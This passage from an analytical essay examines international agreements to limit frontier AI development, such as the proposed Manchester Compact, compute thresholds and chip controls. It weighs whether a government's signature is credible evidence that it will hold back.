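Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under the proposed agreement, the two countries would therefore offer other members security and access to AI infrastructure, and put pressure on reluctant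 states, with sanctions if necessary. Such measures make a signature weaker evidence of restraint, because a government that joins to avoid sanctions may want to race as much as it did before. But the same measures may stop it from racing, in which case the agreement would constrain more states.

A small club of advanced states could set stricter terms. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports criticism that such clubs deepen the divide between members and non-members, as critics also say of the nuclear regime. Resentment would make refusals harder to interpret, since a government that stayed out because it found the terms unfair might have no wish to race, as Argentina and Brazil showed with the NPT.

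Graded commitments ease the conflict, since every state can take the easy steps, but the most dangerous states may still refuse the strict ones.

### Proposals for new agreements

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept out of the reach of bad actors.

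Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to ask for a pause and wants institutions that can set safeguards and standards. Framework conventions usually begin with general duties and add stricter protocols later, so signing early would reveal little about a state's restraint, but each later protocol could test it.

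Paul Scharre of CNAS, an American think tank, has suggested a bargain closer to the NPT's. As CyberScoop describes it, an international regime would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models and monitor who is training the most capable ones. Countries that accepted the controls would get easier access to such models for peaceful uses.

Two other proposals would restrict development directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes requiring audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and giving a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some 2025 models already exceeded, and requiring approval and monitoring above 10²². Under their proposal, no one could keep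 more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

The United States and China, the countries that matter most, could do everything these proposals would forbid, and neither has stopped. The proposals differ more on the remaining checks.

| Proposal | Cost of entry for a leading AI power | Could others see a breach? | An event that would test it |
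|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Low, as described so far | Only if independent experts get real access | Experts find a serious fault in a member's most valuable model |
| Scharre's bargain | Depends on whether the controls apply to its own companies | Probably, for large data centres | A member becomes able to train its own leading model |
| Audits with a power to pause | Low until an institute orders a pause | Yes, for models that developers submit | The first order to pause |
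| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Very high | Probably for chips, less so for research | A country outside the agreement starts to catch up |

A government that intended to race could endorse the Compact's four guardrails as they stand. Even a sincere signatory might fail to keep the promise of control, because nobody may know how. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Endorsing the guardrail on independent checks could be much better evidence of restraint, depending on the standards that the institute has promised to publish before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues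 that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Their agreement to detailed checks would be better evidence than the whole G20's support for the general principle.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek an international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. If a law follows the Compact, it will be hard to tell whether the Compact caused it, because Britain might have passed the same law sooner if it had not been waiting for other countries.

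Scharre's bargain has the same weakness as the NPT's. Most countries could never have trained a leading model, so they would give up nothing by signing. The chip controls might still slow the spread of dangerous models, regardless of what the members wanted.

Scher and colleagues' terms would make a signature far more convincing evidence of restraint, but they accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Breaches would also become harder to detect over time, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at their lower threshold could match one at the upper threshold today. They would therefore also restrict research, where inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence instead of counting chips.

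### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

The NPT covers nearly every state, but an AI agreement might depend on only two. With so few capable states, researchers would have no group of similar non-members to compare them with, so evidence of restraint would have to come from the history of each government's decisions.

Precedent gives little reason to expect a strict AI agreement between major powers. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share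 an understanding of what would make AI stable. If so, a commitment that required major sacrifices from these powers would be strong evidence that their views had changed, and the treaty might be more a result of that change than its cause.

The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* notes that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that its makers could not control might kill them along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have a reason to hold back without any treaty, though it might still want one to stop less worried rivals. Its restraint would last only as long as the belief, and the temptation to race could return within weeks if its scientists announced that they had solved the control problem.

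Incentives may also change while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a signature could be good evidence of restraint in the first year of a pause and poor evidence in the third, even if the government's intentions had stayed the same.

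The exit terms matter for the same reason. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken. With longer notice, members might still be bound while an outsider overtook them. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so the notice period would use up more than half of it. A government may be more willing to join if it can leave this quickly, but it is never legally bound for more than the next four months.

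Private companies build the most advanced models, so a government's signature is only indirect evidence of what those companies will do. Suppose the companies would race if left alone, there is an 80 per cent chance that the government means to hold back, and there is a 75 per cent chance that it could then make them comply. The chance that the country holds back is then 60 per cent. Finke also expects developers to work hard to meet any condition for lifting the limits, whether or not that makes AI safer.

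Developers could make their own agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that they set common limits on capability and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the idea but doubts that companies can police themselves, because a firm with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind. Such a pact would do well on the check for capability, since its signatories are the firms that could cross the limits, but badly on visibility unless they give outsiders access to their research.

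A government's signature on an AI agreement would be stronger evidence of restraint if its officials had the legal power to stop a company's training run, and stronger still if they had used that power against a company that wanted to continue.
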